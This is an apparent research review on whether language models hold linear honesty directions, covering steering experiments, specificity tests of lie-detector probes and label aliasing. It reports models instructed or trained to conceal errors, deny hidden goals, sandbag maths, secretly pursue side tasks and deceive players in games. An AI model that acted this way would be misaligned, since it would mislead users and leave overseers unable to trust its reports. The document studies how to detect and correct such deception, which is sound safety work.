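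In one of Glover's examples, a small Gemma model played an agent that had to report its own error rate, which the prompt gave as 12.0%. Told to conceal the problem, the model reported a slight uptick and a return to its "standard 3.2%". With the steering vector added, it reported 12.0%. The vector came from averages over many scenarios and didn't contain that number, so later layers must have retrieved it from the prompt. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a similar process. By the last steered layer, the activations lay between the clusters for lies and for truthful answers, and later, unsteered layers often continued the change.

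The timing also fits a setting, since Luikham got the most effective steering vectors from the last token of the prompt, before the model had asserted anything. Probes could barely predict spontaneous deception from that token, but this doesn't rule out a setting. If a model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth after exactly the same prompt, its activations before the first word are identical in both cases, so no direction could predict which reply will follow. At that point the setting can only be a tendency, and the first few randomly chosen words may decide whether the model lies.

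### The false-belief test

Honesty steering should move answers towards what the model believes, while truthfulness steering should move them towards the facts. As with truth and honesty detectors, only questions the model gets wrong can distinguish the two.

Suppose a model has correct beliefs about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and we tell it to lie about all of them. It reverses every answer, so 20 of its lies are true, like Samantha's claim that the Earth is round.

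| Condition | Correct answers where the belief is true (of 80) | Correct answers where the belief is false (of 20) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, no steering | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Perfect honesty steering | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Perfect truthfulness steering | 80 | 20 | 100% |

Both kinds of steering greatly improve overall accuracy. They differ on the 20 false beliefs, where honesty steering should make every answer wrong.

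A vector can't supply facts that the model lacks, so truthfulness steering can succeed on those 20 questions only if the model has some trace of the right answer. It might have one for a popular misconception that it usually repeats but that was also debunked in its training data. A good version of the test would include such questions, because on the others the model might contain only the false belief.

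No steering study seems to have cleanly separated honesty from truthfulness. Many measure only truthfulness. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a gain of about 17% for Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA, using a score that combines how true and how informative the answers are. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a "dishonesty" direction, but its steering experiment also counts incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions.

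MASK has the necessary labels, because Ren and colleagues compare the model's statement with its belief and its belief with the facts. But the main steering studies that use MASK don't report honesty separately for cases where the model's belief is false. Research on probes also tends to leave these cases out. For example, von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the model's default belief was wrong.

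A vector's name also may not match what it represents. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) presents evidence that probes trained on true and false statements may track what the model believes rather than the facts. Steering along a "truth" direction could therefore be steering the model's honesty.

In the closest experiment, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned a model to say, in a follow-up turn, whether its previous answer was true. The paper used hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. When the model was trained to give follow-up replies that matched the facts but contradicted its belief, the training mostly stopped making it more honest elsewhere. Much, but not all, of the benefit returned when the replies matched its belief but contradicted the facts. This suggests that models can learn a general habit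 of reporting their beliefs, distinct from being correct, but it doesn't show whether one direction controls that habit.

Researchers could build the steering version by giving a model a false belief, telling it to lie about that belief, and checking whether steering it toward honesty makes it state the false belief again. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that absorbed false facts from synthetic training documents. For plausible facts, this worked even when the documents opened with a warning that they were false. Researchers would first have to verify that the model holds the belief, as Cooney and colleagues found with models trained to lie.

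### One vector in several settings

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for a general setting. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two prompts, identical except that one ends with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over the model's own replies, fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the honest replies from the dishonest ones, and used its weights as the honesty direction.

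They then steered Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two methods change only the tokens that score below the classifier's threshold. Target steering moves them all to the same high score, while mirror steering reflects them across the threshold. With a threshold of 2, a basic reflection would move a score of 1 to 3 and a score of −4 to 8. The table shows the effect on MASK and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

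| Steering | Honesty on MASK | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The gains were largest when the model had to lie about facts it knew or facts in the prompt, and smaller in other scenarios, such as ones about statistics. Uniform steering is the clearest example of the mechanism above, because applying the same vector to every question made the model contradict its beliefs roughly half as often.

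The exam results complicate this, because nobody pressures the model to lie on MMLU. It should already be reporting what it believes, so switching on an honest setting should change nothing. Target steering lowered the score by 16 percentage points, so it also disturbed the model's knowledge or its ability to use it. Herbster and colleagues explain that ordinary text scored near or below the threshold on Llama, so target steering treated it as dishonest and moved it a long way. Mirror steering barely moves tokens close to the threshold, so its result of 75.5% is better evidence for an honesty setting than the higher figure for target steering.

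The training scenarios also allow a narrower explanation, because in every one the model has made a mistake and the honest reply admits it. For the claim "I made a mistake", $b$ is always +1, so a vector that favours admissions would fit the data as well as one that favours honesty. Glover's scenarios have the same bias, and another of his examples suggests that it matters. In the prompt, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months, but the steered model told the customer that it "degrades completely" and can't be fixed. The automated grader gave this reply a deception score of zero. A tendency to admit mistakes is less able to explain the gains on MASK, because many of its questions concern ordinary facts. Asking a steered model about a mistake it hasn't made would test the narrower explanation directly.

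The vector's effect also depends on which tokens are steered. On 112 new scenarios about mistakes, Llama's honesty score was 93 out of 100 when the prompt told it to be truthful and 24 when the prompt told it to deflect. Steering every token raised the score of 24 to between 62 and 77, but steering only the tokens of the reply raised it to between 38 and 42. Much of the effect therefore comes from changing how the model processes the prompt. A disposition to be honest or dishonest may form while the model reads the prompt, or the vector may just weaken the instruction to deflect.

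Settings without such an instruction help separate these explanations. In the game Among Us, impostors hide among a group of crewmates and usually have to deceive them to win. When Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors with the same direction, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The 80% is better evidence of honesty, because target steering greatly lowered this model's benchmark scores and the impostors may have lost more often by playing worse. Herbster and colleagues nevertheless attribute both increases to honesty, because they say neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities.

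The direction also worked on models that had changed since the researchers extracted it. When models were fine-tuned to hide an unusual behaviour, an investigating agent uncovered it in 83 to 91% of cases with steering and 42 to 44% without. Mirror steering raised an emergently misaligned Llama's honesty on MASK from 46.2% to 74.6%. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post about the study, gives about a 50% chance that the direction covers forms of misalignment the team hasn't tested.

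### A game with no instruction to lie

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested the direction in a game where nothing told the model to deceive anyone. Four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone or 1 point each to two agents who share. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent secretly learns which room is the death room, and all four can exchange messages before choosing.

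The informed agent was Qwen3.6-27B, and the other three were copies of a Gemma model. Casey and colleagues applied target steering with the honesty vector that Herbster and colleagues extracted for Qwen. The strength $\alpha$ sets how far above the average honest score the method moves a token, so even $\alpha = 0$ is a weak intervention. Each condition had 49 games.

| Condition | Deceptive | Honest | Someone else entered the death room | Informed agent alone with food |
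|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86% | not given | 92% | 80% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 67% | 6% | 80% | 76% |
| $\alpha = 12$ | 35% | 39% | 69% | 71% |
| $\alpha = 24$ | 4% | 67% | 12% | 35% |
| $\alpha = 36$ | 0% | 92% | 0% | 27% |

In most of the remaining games, the agent was both deceptive and honest. At intermediate strengths, it often guided another agent towards the death room and disclosed the danger later. We would expect this steady change with strength if the vector acts on a setting that the model uses. The agent had no instruction to deceive, so the vector can't have worked only by cancelling one.

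The setting may still be something other than narrow honesty. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it keeps quiet about the death room, although staying silent isn't asserting anything. A vector that made the model more forthcoming or more cooperative could produce the same results. Reduced ability is a less likely explanation, because every choice of room registered and no game action failed. However, the agent's private notes did become more repetitive at higher strengths in test runs without a length limit.

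A direction might also control honesty in a model's current reply without measuring any stable trait. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a LessWrong post, argues that models often behave dishonestly without a coherent disposition to deceive. It describes models trained on their own plausible but false reasoning. This training usually had nearly the same wider effects as training on true reasoning, and even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to little dishonesty elsewhere.

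### A direction that failed to steer

*Rift* reports the opposite pattern, in which probes detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.93 but steering failed completely. However, the probes and the steering vector were built from different representations. The probes were trained on lists of each activation's similarities to 48 reference prompts, which allowed comparison between models of different sizes. The AUROC measures how well a probe trained on one model's lists detected lies in another model. The steering vector was the average difference between lying and honest activations in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

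Adding this vector never made the model give a specific, plausible false answer about any of the eight facts in the test, at any layer or strength. It seemed at first to make the model lie because the correct word disappeared from all eight answers, but those answers were nonsense. Asked about Everest, for instance, the model produced "Snowfall". Moderate steering made the model say that it wasn't sure. Subtracting the vector from runs in which the model was lying never restored the true answer.

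Eight facts are too few to rule out a modest effect. If steering had a 31% chance of working on each fact, it would fail on all eight about 5% of the time. The vector may also have represented something other than lying, because most of the lies came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, and the steered text read like fiction. But a direction from a bluffing game did no better. In a separate test on GPT-2, an older and smaller model that had been trained to lie after a trigger, steering raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20.

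Glover's results suggest that the layer and strength of steering matter a great deal. In four larger models, steering raised the share of honest replies from at most 7% to between 77 and 99%, even though the prompt ordered the model to hide the problem. When the prompt asked for honesty, the share was at most 11%. Depending on the model, the deception direction could be read at 17 to 60 layers but could steer the model at only 3 to 9. Steering too strongly made the model repeat itself incoherently.

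Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, found a similar sensitivity on MASK. Steering a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at one layer lowered its honesty score from 27.0 to 24.4, while steering it across layers, most strongly in the middle, raised the score to 33.9. For a Mistral model, steering at one layer worked better, raising the score from 18.9 to 40.7, compared with 32.9 for steering across layers.

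### What steering can establish

When steering makes a model report what it believes across many unrelated questions, later layers must be combining the vector with information about each question. This is good evidence that the model has a mechanism for honest reporting that a single vector can switch on. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that vector, and researchers would have to test this with the removal experiments that Zou and colleagues recommend.

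A failed steering experiment is harder to interpret, because a direction that does represent a disposition can seem to have no effect when steered at the wrong layer or strength. Steering may also fail because the direction represents the result of a comparison. If a model chooses its answer first and then registers that the answer contradicts its belief, changing that signal comes too late to change the answer. Failure therefore counts against the claim that a particular direction represents a disposition, but the direction could still represent a mismatch between the model's answer and its belief.

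If the direction is a setting, changing it before the model answers should affect the answer, whereas changing a mismatch signal should affect what the model does next, such as whether it admits to having lied. Researchers could test this by letting the model finish a lie without steering, then adding the vector only when they ask, "Did you lie?" They would need to do the same after honest answers, since a vector that only encourages confession would also make the model admit to lies it never told.

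## What does a failed specificity test show?

A direction can detect lies, and even change how often a model tells them, while representing something that merely accompanies lying. Specificity tests check for this by using text that contains the suspected accompaniment, such as talk of deception, but no dishonesty. A direction that still responds fails the test, and proposed honesty directions often do. At least five different problems can cause a failure, and only two of them would support the conclusion that honesty has no direction of its own.

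### A detector that flags honest text

The best-known example is a 2025 probe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Like Zou and colleagues, they paired simple facts with instructions to be honest or dishonest, then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction preceded each fact. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives its AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. But Natarajan and colleagues point out that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses too, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conceded that its output depends partly on whether the scenario is about deception.

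A high AUROC doesn't rule out false positives on honest replies about deception. Suppose lies score between 8 and 10, ordinary honest replies between 0 and 2, and honest replies about deception between 7 and 9. The AUROC is 1 on a test that contains only lies and ordinary honest replies, but a threshold of 5 would also flag every honest reply about deception.

A researcher had found a broader version of the problem in 2024, using a detector built with Zou and colleagues' method for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The detector caught hallucinations and lies the model was asked to tell, but it also responded when the model wrote fiction, produced correct code or did simple arithmetic. Replacing dollars with made-up "qubiots" in a subtraction problem was enough to trigger it. According to Natarajan and colleagues' summary, the detector distinguished recalling facts from other tasks. When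 the researcher added fiction to the training data, labeled as honest, the detector stopped flagging stories but still flagged code and arithmetic.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on text that is false or deceptive in content but misleads no one. One probe was trained with the honest and dishonest instructions, the other with role-play in which characters have a reason to lie or tell the truth. Both flagged 87 to 100% of sarcastic answers, counterfactual statements, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and lines the model recited as an actor in rehearsal. They flagged less than 36% of responses in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie from a story.

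The recited lines and the translations both repeat lies from the same role-play dataset, so the presence of a lie in the text can't be the whole explanation. Speaking as the character also seems to matter. When a medieval peasant character sincerely stated medieval beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the instruction probe flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the probes they tested.

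Whether sarcasm is a fair test depends on what the direction should represent. A sarcastic speaker says something they don't believe, but doesn't assert it. A direction that represents whether a sentence matches the model's belief would therefore flag sarcasm even if it worked perfectly. To pass, it would also have to represent whether the model is asserting the sentence.

### Five explanations

A probe can fail a specificity test for several reasons. The training examples may never have separated honesty from a property that accompanied it, so the probe did not learn to tell them apart. Even with good examples, the researchers may have read the activation at a layer or token where the signal is weak or mixed with something else. The model may represent honesty in a form that no single direction can capture. For example, it may store what it believes and what it asserts, but not whether the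 two match. Or the model may not represent honesty at all. Finally, the labels in the test may be wrong and the probe right.

| Explanation | Further result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The training examples didn't separate honesty from a companion | A new probe of the same kind, at the same layer and token, passes after training on examples where the two come apart |
| The researchers read the activation in the wrong place | The same training examples give a direction that passes at another layer or token |
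| Honesty is present but not linear | With well-separated labels, nonlinear probes pass on new material while linear probes fail at every layer and token |
| The model has no representation of honesty | Linear and nonlinear probes both fail everywhere, even with plentiful data and verified beliefs |
| The test's labels are wrong | An independent check changes the labels, and the original probe then agrees with them |

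Each row requires changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. A researcher who changes the examples, the layer and the type of probe together may get a better detector without learning why the old one failed. A probe can also fail for several reasons at once.

### When two properties share a label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* studies the problem with training examples in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell allies the true bit and rivals the other one. It answers with a letter that stands for 0 or 1, and the letter code changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

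| Secret bit | User | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A truth probe trained on these trials is therefore identical to a probe trained for the prescribed answer, because both are fit to the same data. The paper's term for this is perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials or testing on held-out ones doesn't distinguish the two probes, because the labels agree there too.

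On rival trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are opposite labels, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to one. The AUROC for truth is the share of pairs in which a trial with bit 1 scores above a trial with bit 0. For the prescribed answer, the two groups swap places, so every pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong one, and vice versa. Suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for truth, so that AUROC is 0.25. The other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC is 0.75.

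The main experiment used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned, through training with rewards, to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, over three separately trained copies of the model. The same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three copies. The bit was therefore still linearly readable, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

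The second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, 700 against roughly 350, and the paper doesn't compare the two with equal numbers. But a shortage of data would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, not towards 0. At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the second probe isn't just the first with its sign flipped, which would give a cosine of −1.

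Aliasing can lead to an inversion, but it doesn't always. A Llama and a Mistral model learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so they were wrong about half the time. Probes trained on their ally trials still ranked rival trials fairly well by truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When two labels coincide in training, the training data don't determine which property the probe will follow elsewhere, and that property can differ from model to model.

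The most important limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe could score 1.000 by reading a copy of the prompt that the model carries forward, so that score isn't evidence that the model believes anything. The task where the model must infer the bit is a better test, but two of the models tested on it lied on only 54.5% and 63.9% of rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed. The result that a model always lies while a truth probe scores near zero is therefore limited to facts stated in the prompt.

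The game has a second aliasing problem, which matters more for honesty than for truth. If a model never lies to allies and always lies to rivals, "the model lied" and "the user is a rival" are the same label. Training on trials with both allies and rivals separates truth from the prescribed answer, but it can't separate dishonesty from the presence of a rival unless the model sometimes answers rivals honestly or lies to allies.

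### How often the instruction and the lie agree

Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions have a similar problem, because a deceptive instruction and an actual lie usually come together. If each trial appears once with each instruction, and the deceptive one asks for a lie, the two labels agree on a share of trials equal to

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

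Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the rates at which the model lies after the honest and deceptive instructions. A Llama model in *The Truth Was Never Gone* lied on 11.8% of rival trials after the honest instruction and 68.8% after the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of them. A Gemma model always obeyed both instructions, which made the labels identical.

Obedient models therefore provide little evidence about what a probe detects. If a model always obeys, the labels never disagree. If the labels agree 95% of the time, we need about 500 trials to get 25 disagreements, and if they agree 99% of the time, we need about 2,500.

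Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe is an extreme case because its training data contain no lies. They inserted true facts as the model's replies, so the probe can learn only what the instruction changes, which includes talk of deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar experiment with inserted replies that don't state the secret bit. Although none of these replies were lies, the probe identified the instruction with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when the test used new wordings and new trials. On this account, we should expect such a probe to flag honest text about deception. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's success on insider trading is more surprising, and suggests that the instruction's effect overlaps with something present in real lies.

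### Refitting the probe or keeping it fixed

A specificity test can also mislead if researchers train a new probe for every condition. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes giving the same Llama model 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. When each of 14 wordings had its own truth probe, trained on ally trials, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. But a single frozen probe, trained with the remaining wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so the low scores don't show that some wordings inverted the model's representation of truth.

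The largest gap came from one wording on which the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both probes had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, and both were applied to the same activations, so the difference comes entirely from the probes. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the low score, because another wording produced almost the same rate of lying (80.3% compared with 80.5%) and its refitted probe scored 0.998.

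Freezing a direction isn't always the better choice. On a task where a Gemma model had to infer a bit, directions trained on stated bits fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether one particular direction keeps its meaning in a new setting, whereas a refitted probe tests whether some direction works there.

### Fifteen characters and three companions

von Klinski and colleagues applied the same reasoning to lie detectors. They wrote prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. Three models answered 1,486 questions, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, so the flat-earther lies whenever he says that the Earth is flat.

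In the original data, the prompt gives the label away, because every lie follows a character prompt and every honest answer follows the assistant prompt. von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which they inserted both answers after the character prompt. They also built three tests that each set honesty against one possible companion:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds, the wrong answer is always the more likely continuation.
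- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The correct answer contradicts her belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the incorrect "[11]" follows it.

The evaluation covered eight earlier probes, plus a version of one of them adapted to chat. The table gives AUROCs for some of these probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means that every honest answer scored above every lie.

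| Probe | Separate prompts | Character prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
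| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five probes look like good lie detectors when the two answers follow separate prompts, but two of the probes score below chance when the answers share a prompt. The inserted answers don't explain this drop on their own, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt instead.

Compliance was the hardest test. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on it, and that probe ranked answers backwards on the persona-belief test, with an AUROC of 0. Probes may often pick up compliance along with honesty because of how they are trained. When researchers pair a true statement with an honest instruction and a dishonest one, the statement follows the first instruction and violates the second, so the examples labelled honest are also the compliant ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues leave out the last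 five tokens of each statement, so that the probe trains only on tokens that come before the fact is complete. This should weaken the effect but may not remove it.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe, an ordinary logistic regression, on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some containing "not". They added questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, such as saying "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted both "Yes" and "No" as answers and labelled each by whether it was correct. In these examples, the honest answer is always the disobedient and unlikely one, so a probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would get them wrong.

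This result favours the explanation based on training examples, because changing the examples produced a direction that passed while the model and the linear form of the probe stayed the same. The pattern of failures also varied between models. The chat version of the truth probe scored 0.791 on persona belief in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. A failure on one model is therefore not evidence that the training method fails on models in general.

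### The wrong layer or token

von Klinski and colleagues also built up the new probe one step at a time, which separates the effect of the training examples from the effect of where they read the activation. An earlier truth probe, read at the last word of each statement, scored 0.628 on the characters with separate prompts. When they trained and read it at the marker that ends the assistant's turn, the score rose to 0.900. With a shared character prompt, it rose from 0.607 to 0.898.

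Moving the probe raised its compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. The chat version scored 0.105, and adding the questions with wrong-answer instructions to its training examples raised this to 1.000. Most of the original probe's trouble with the characters came from reading in the wrong place, but it failed on compliance because of its training examples.

A probe's result also depends on the layer. Al Zami and colleagues found that on Llama's knowledge reports, a probe at layer 20 ranked lies backwards, but a probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked them well. In one of the Gemma models that always lied to rivals, the ally-trained truth probe scored 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0 from layer 29 to the end. In every model for which *The Truth Was Never Gone* plots such an inversion, the same kind of probe had reached 1.000 at an earlier layer.

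Choosing an earlier layer would have given a good truth detector in that game, but the training labels would still have been ambiguous. Only the rival trials would show the researcher which property the probe followed. Searching for a layer that passes a specificity test also makes the test part of the training. In a fair search, the researcher chooses the layer using one set of examples and reports the result on another.

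### Nonlinear signals and missing ones

If a model represented honesty, but not linearly, more flexible probes should succeed where linear ones fail. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Telling FIBS*, training four kinds of detector on 163,016 conversations. Half of the conversations contain a statement that contradicts either a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. One detector averages linear probes from up to six layers, and another replaces each linear probe with a small neural network that reads the same activations. The other two combine information across many tokens and layers.

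They then used the detectors to catch AI agents secretly working on a side task. On most of the larger models, the four detectors scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear detector scored 0.89, the small networks 0.94 and the two wider detectors 0.98. The small networks had the same inputs as the linear detector, so their advantage of 0.05 is modest evidence of a nonlinear signal. The wider detectors' further gain may come from reading more layers and tokens. On false statements about politically sensitive topics in China, all four detectors scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

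So linear probes can mostly succeed when their training data are broad enough, and flexibility alone doesn't make up for narrow data, as the quadratic probes in the earlier transfer tests also suggested. Natarajan and colleagues found that linear probes trained on part of a deception dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of their ten datasets. For most of the datasets, then, the activations did separate the examples linearly, even where transferred probes scored poorly. These probes may have relied on peculiarities of each dataset, though, so their high scores aren't evidence that they found honesty.

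It is harder to show that a representation is missing, because any failure could be due to too little training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their detectors were still improving at about 153,000 training examples, so a failure with a few hundred examples is weak evidence that a detector trained on more would also fail.

They also came close to the controlled comparison that the identical-denial tests needed. They compared two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. A detector that uses activations across tokens and layers distinguished the models with an AUROC of 0.995. The activations must therefore differ, which counts against the view that nothing inside the models separates the two cases. But the detector isn't a single direction, and fine-tuning may have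 changed the two models in ways unrelated to honesty.

### When the test is wrong

Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector scored only 0.63 on a model that another team had trained to do badly at maths and to deny having that goal. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. They argue that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal until the conversation gave it evidence. If so, many of the denials labelled as lies were sincere, and the original detector's low scores for them were correct.

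The detector learned mainly from statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation. Adding an example of the hidden behaviour turns the denial into such a statement. The score could therefore also have risen because the denial now resembled the detector's training data, rather than because the model's belief had changed. An independent measure of that belief, before and after adding the example, would help distinguish these explanations.

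A second model shows that whether a detector has failed can depend on what counts as belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. The model denies this goal to both groups. The detector scored 0.997 on the denials to enterprise customers but only 0.75 on those to free users, and at a threshold with 2% false alarms it flagged 2% of the denials to free users. The detector failed on these if we attribute the goal to the whole network, but it was correct if the persona that serves free users doesn't believe it has the goal.

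Mistakes in datasets can be more mundane. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the 150 scenarios in the DeceptionBench benchmark had at least one prompt that left out a fact needed to recognise the deception. In one, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The grader has been told that the donation never happened, but the prompt doesn't mention it, so a model that presents the certificate may be honest.

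Labelling errors limit the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose 18% of the supposed lies in a test are really honest replies. A perfect detector ranks the other 82% above every honest reply, but does no better than chance on the mislabelled ones, so its AUROC is $0.82 \times 1 + 0.18 \times 0.5 = 0.91$. Role-play can cause more systematic labelling errors because, as Smith and colleagues argue, the model may have no intention to deceive. If most of the supposed lies were fiction, a direction that does represent honesty could score close to 0.5.

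### What failure can rule out

If the labels are sound, a failed specificity test shows that the tested vector responds to something other than honesty, at least at that layer and token of that model. It is only weak evidence against the existence of an honesty direction, which could be any vector at any layer and token. On Llama, the direction from Zou and colleagues' method scored 0.069 on compliance, while the new probe scored 1.000. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the earlier failures that no linear probe could pass.

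Still, failures can add up to evidence against existence, depending on how likely each search was to succeed. Suppose we start out 50% confident that an honesty direction exists, and assume for simplicity that a search never passes a false candidate. A weak search would find the direction 20% of the time if it existed. When it fails, our confidence should drop only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

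If we start out 50% confident that a linear honesty direction exists, and a strong search would find it 90% of the time, one failed search lowers our confidence to about 9%. Five independent weak searches, each with a 20% chance of finding it, would lower our confidence to about 25% if they all failed. But searches that share a flaw aren't independent. If five probes all learn obedience because honesty and obedience coincide in all five training sets, their failures should count as little more than one.

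A strong search would use claims the model believes and claims it disbelieves, with honest and dishonest statements about both, and would verify the beliefs separately. It would separate honesty from obedience, likelihood, role-play and talk of deception. It would train linear and nonlinear probes at many layers and tokens, and test them on kinds of dishonesty left out of training. If the linear probes kept failing while the nonlinear ones passed, that would be good evidence against a single direction. If both kept failing, we should start to doubt that the model represents honesty at all. None of the failures described above comes from a search this thorough.

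### What a pass leaves open

A specificity test can rule out only the companion properties it includes. On Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but 0.171 on the characters when both answers followed the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't identified every companion property.

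They also acknowledge that their new probe's perfect scores are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate these properties. The result for persona belief is more informative than the other two, since the training examples contain no characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters are a broader test, in which the probe did worst on fictional worlds. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the wizard was 0.693 with a shared prompt. The researchers suggest that facts about well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled in the model with facts about the real one.

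Passing the tests also doesn't show that the new probe detects honesty rather than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues left out questions on which the model's default belief is wrong, so a probe that detected only truth would pass every test. Such a probe should still flag sarcasm and recited lies, as the older probes did, so running the new probe on both would be a quick way to learn more about it.

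A direction that detects the right property may still have little effect on the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* steered a Gemma model at layer 32, with instructions to deceive rivals in place, and measured how often it truthfully reported a secret bit of 1. Steering with the direction trained on both allies and rivals, which was the better truth detector, moved that rate only between 36.5% and 52.4%. Steering with the ally-trained direction, which had failed as a truth detector, moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%. The larger effect may only be a bias towards answering 1, because the steering pushed every answer the same way.
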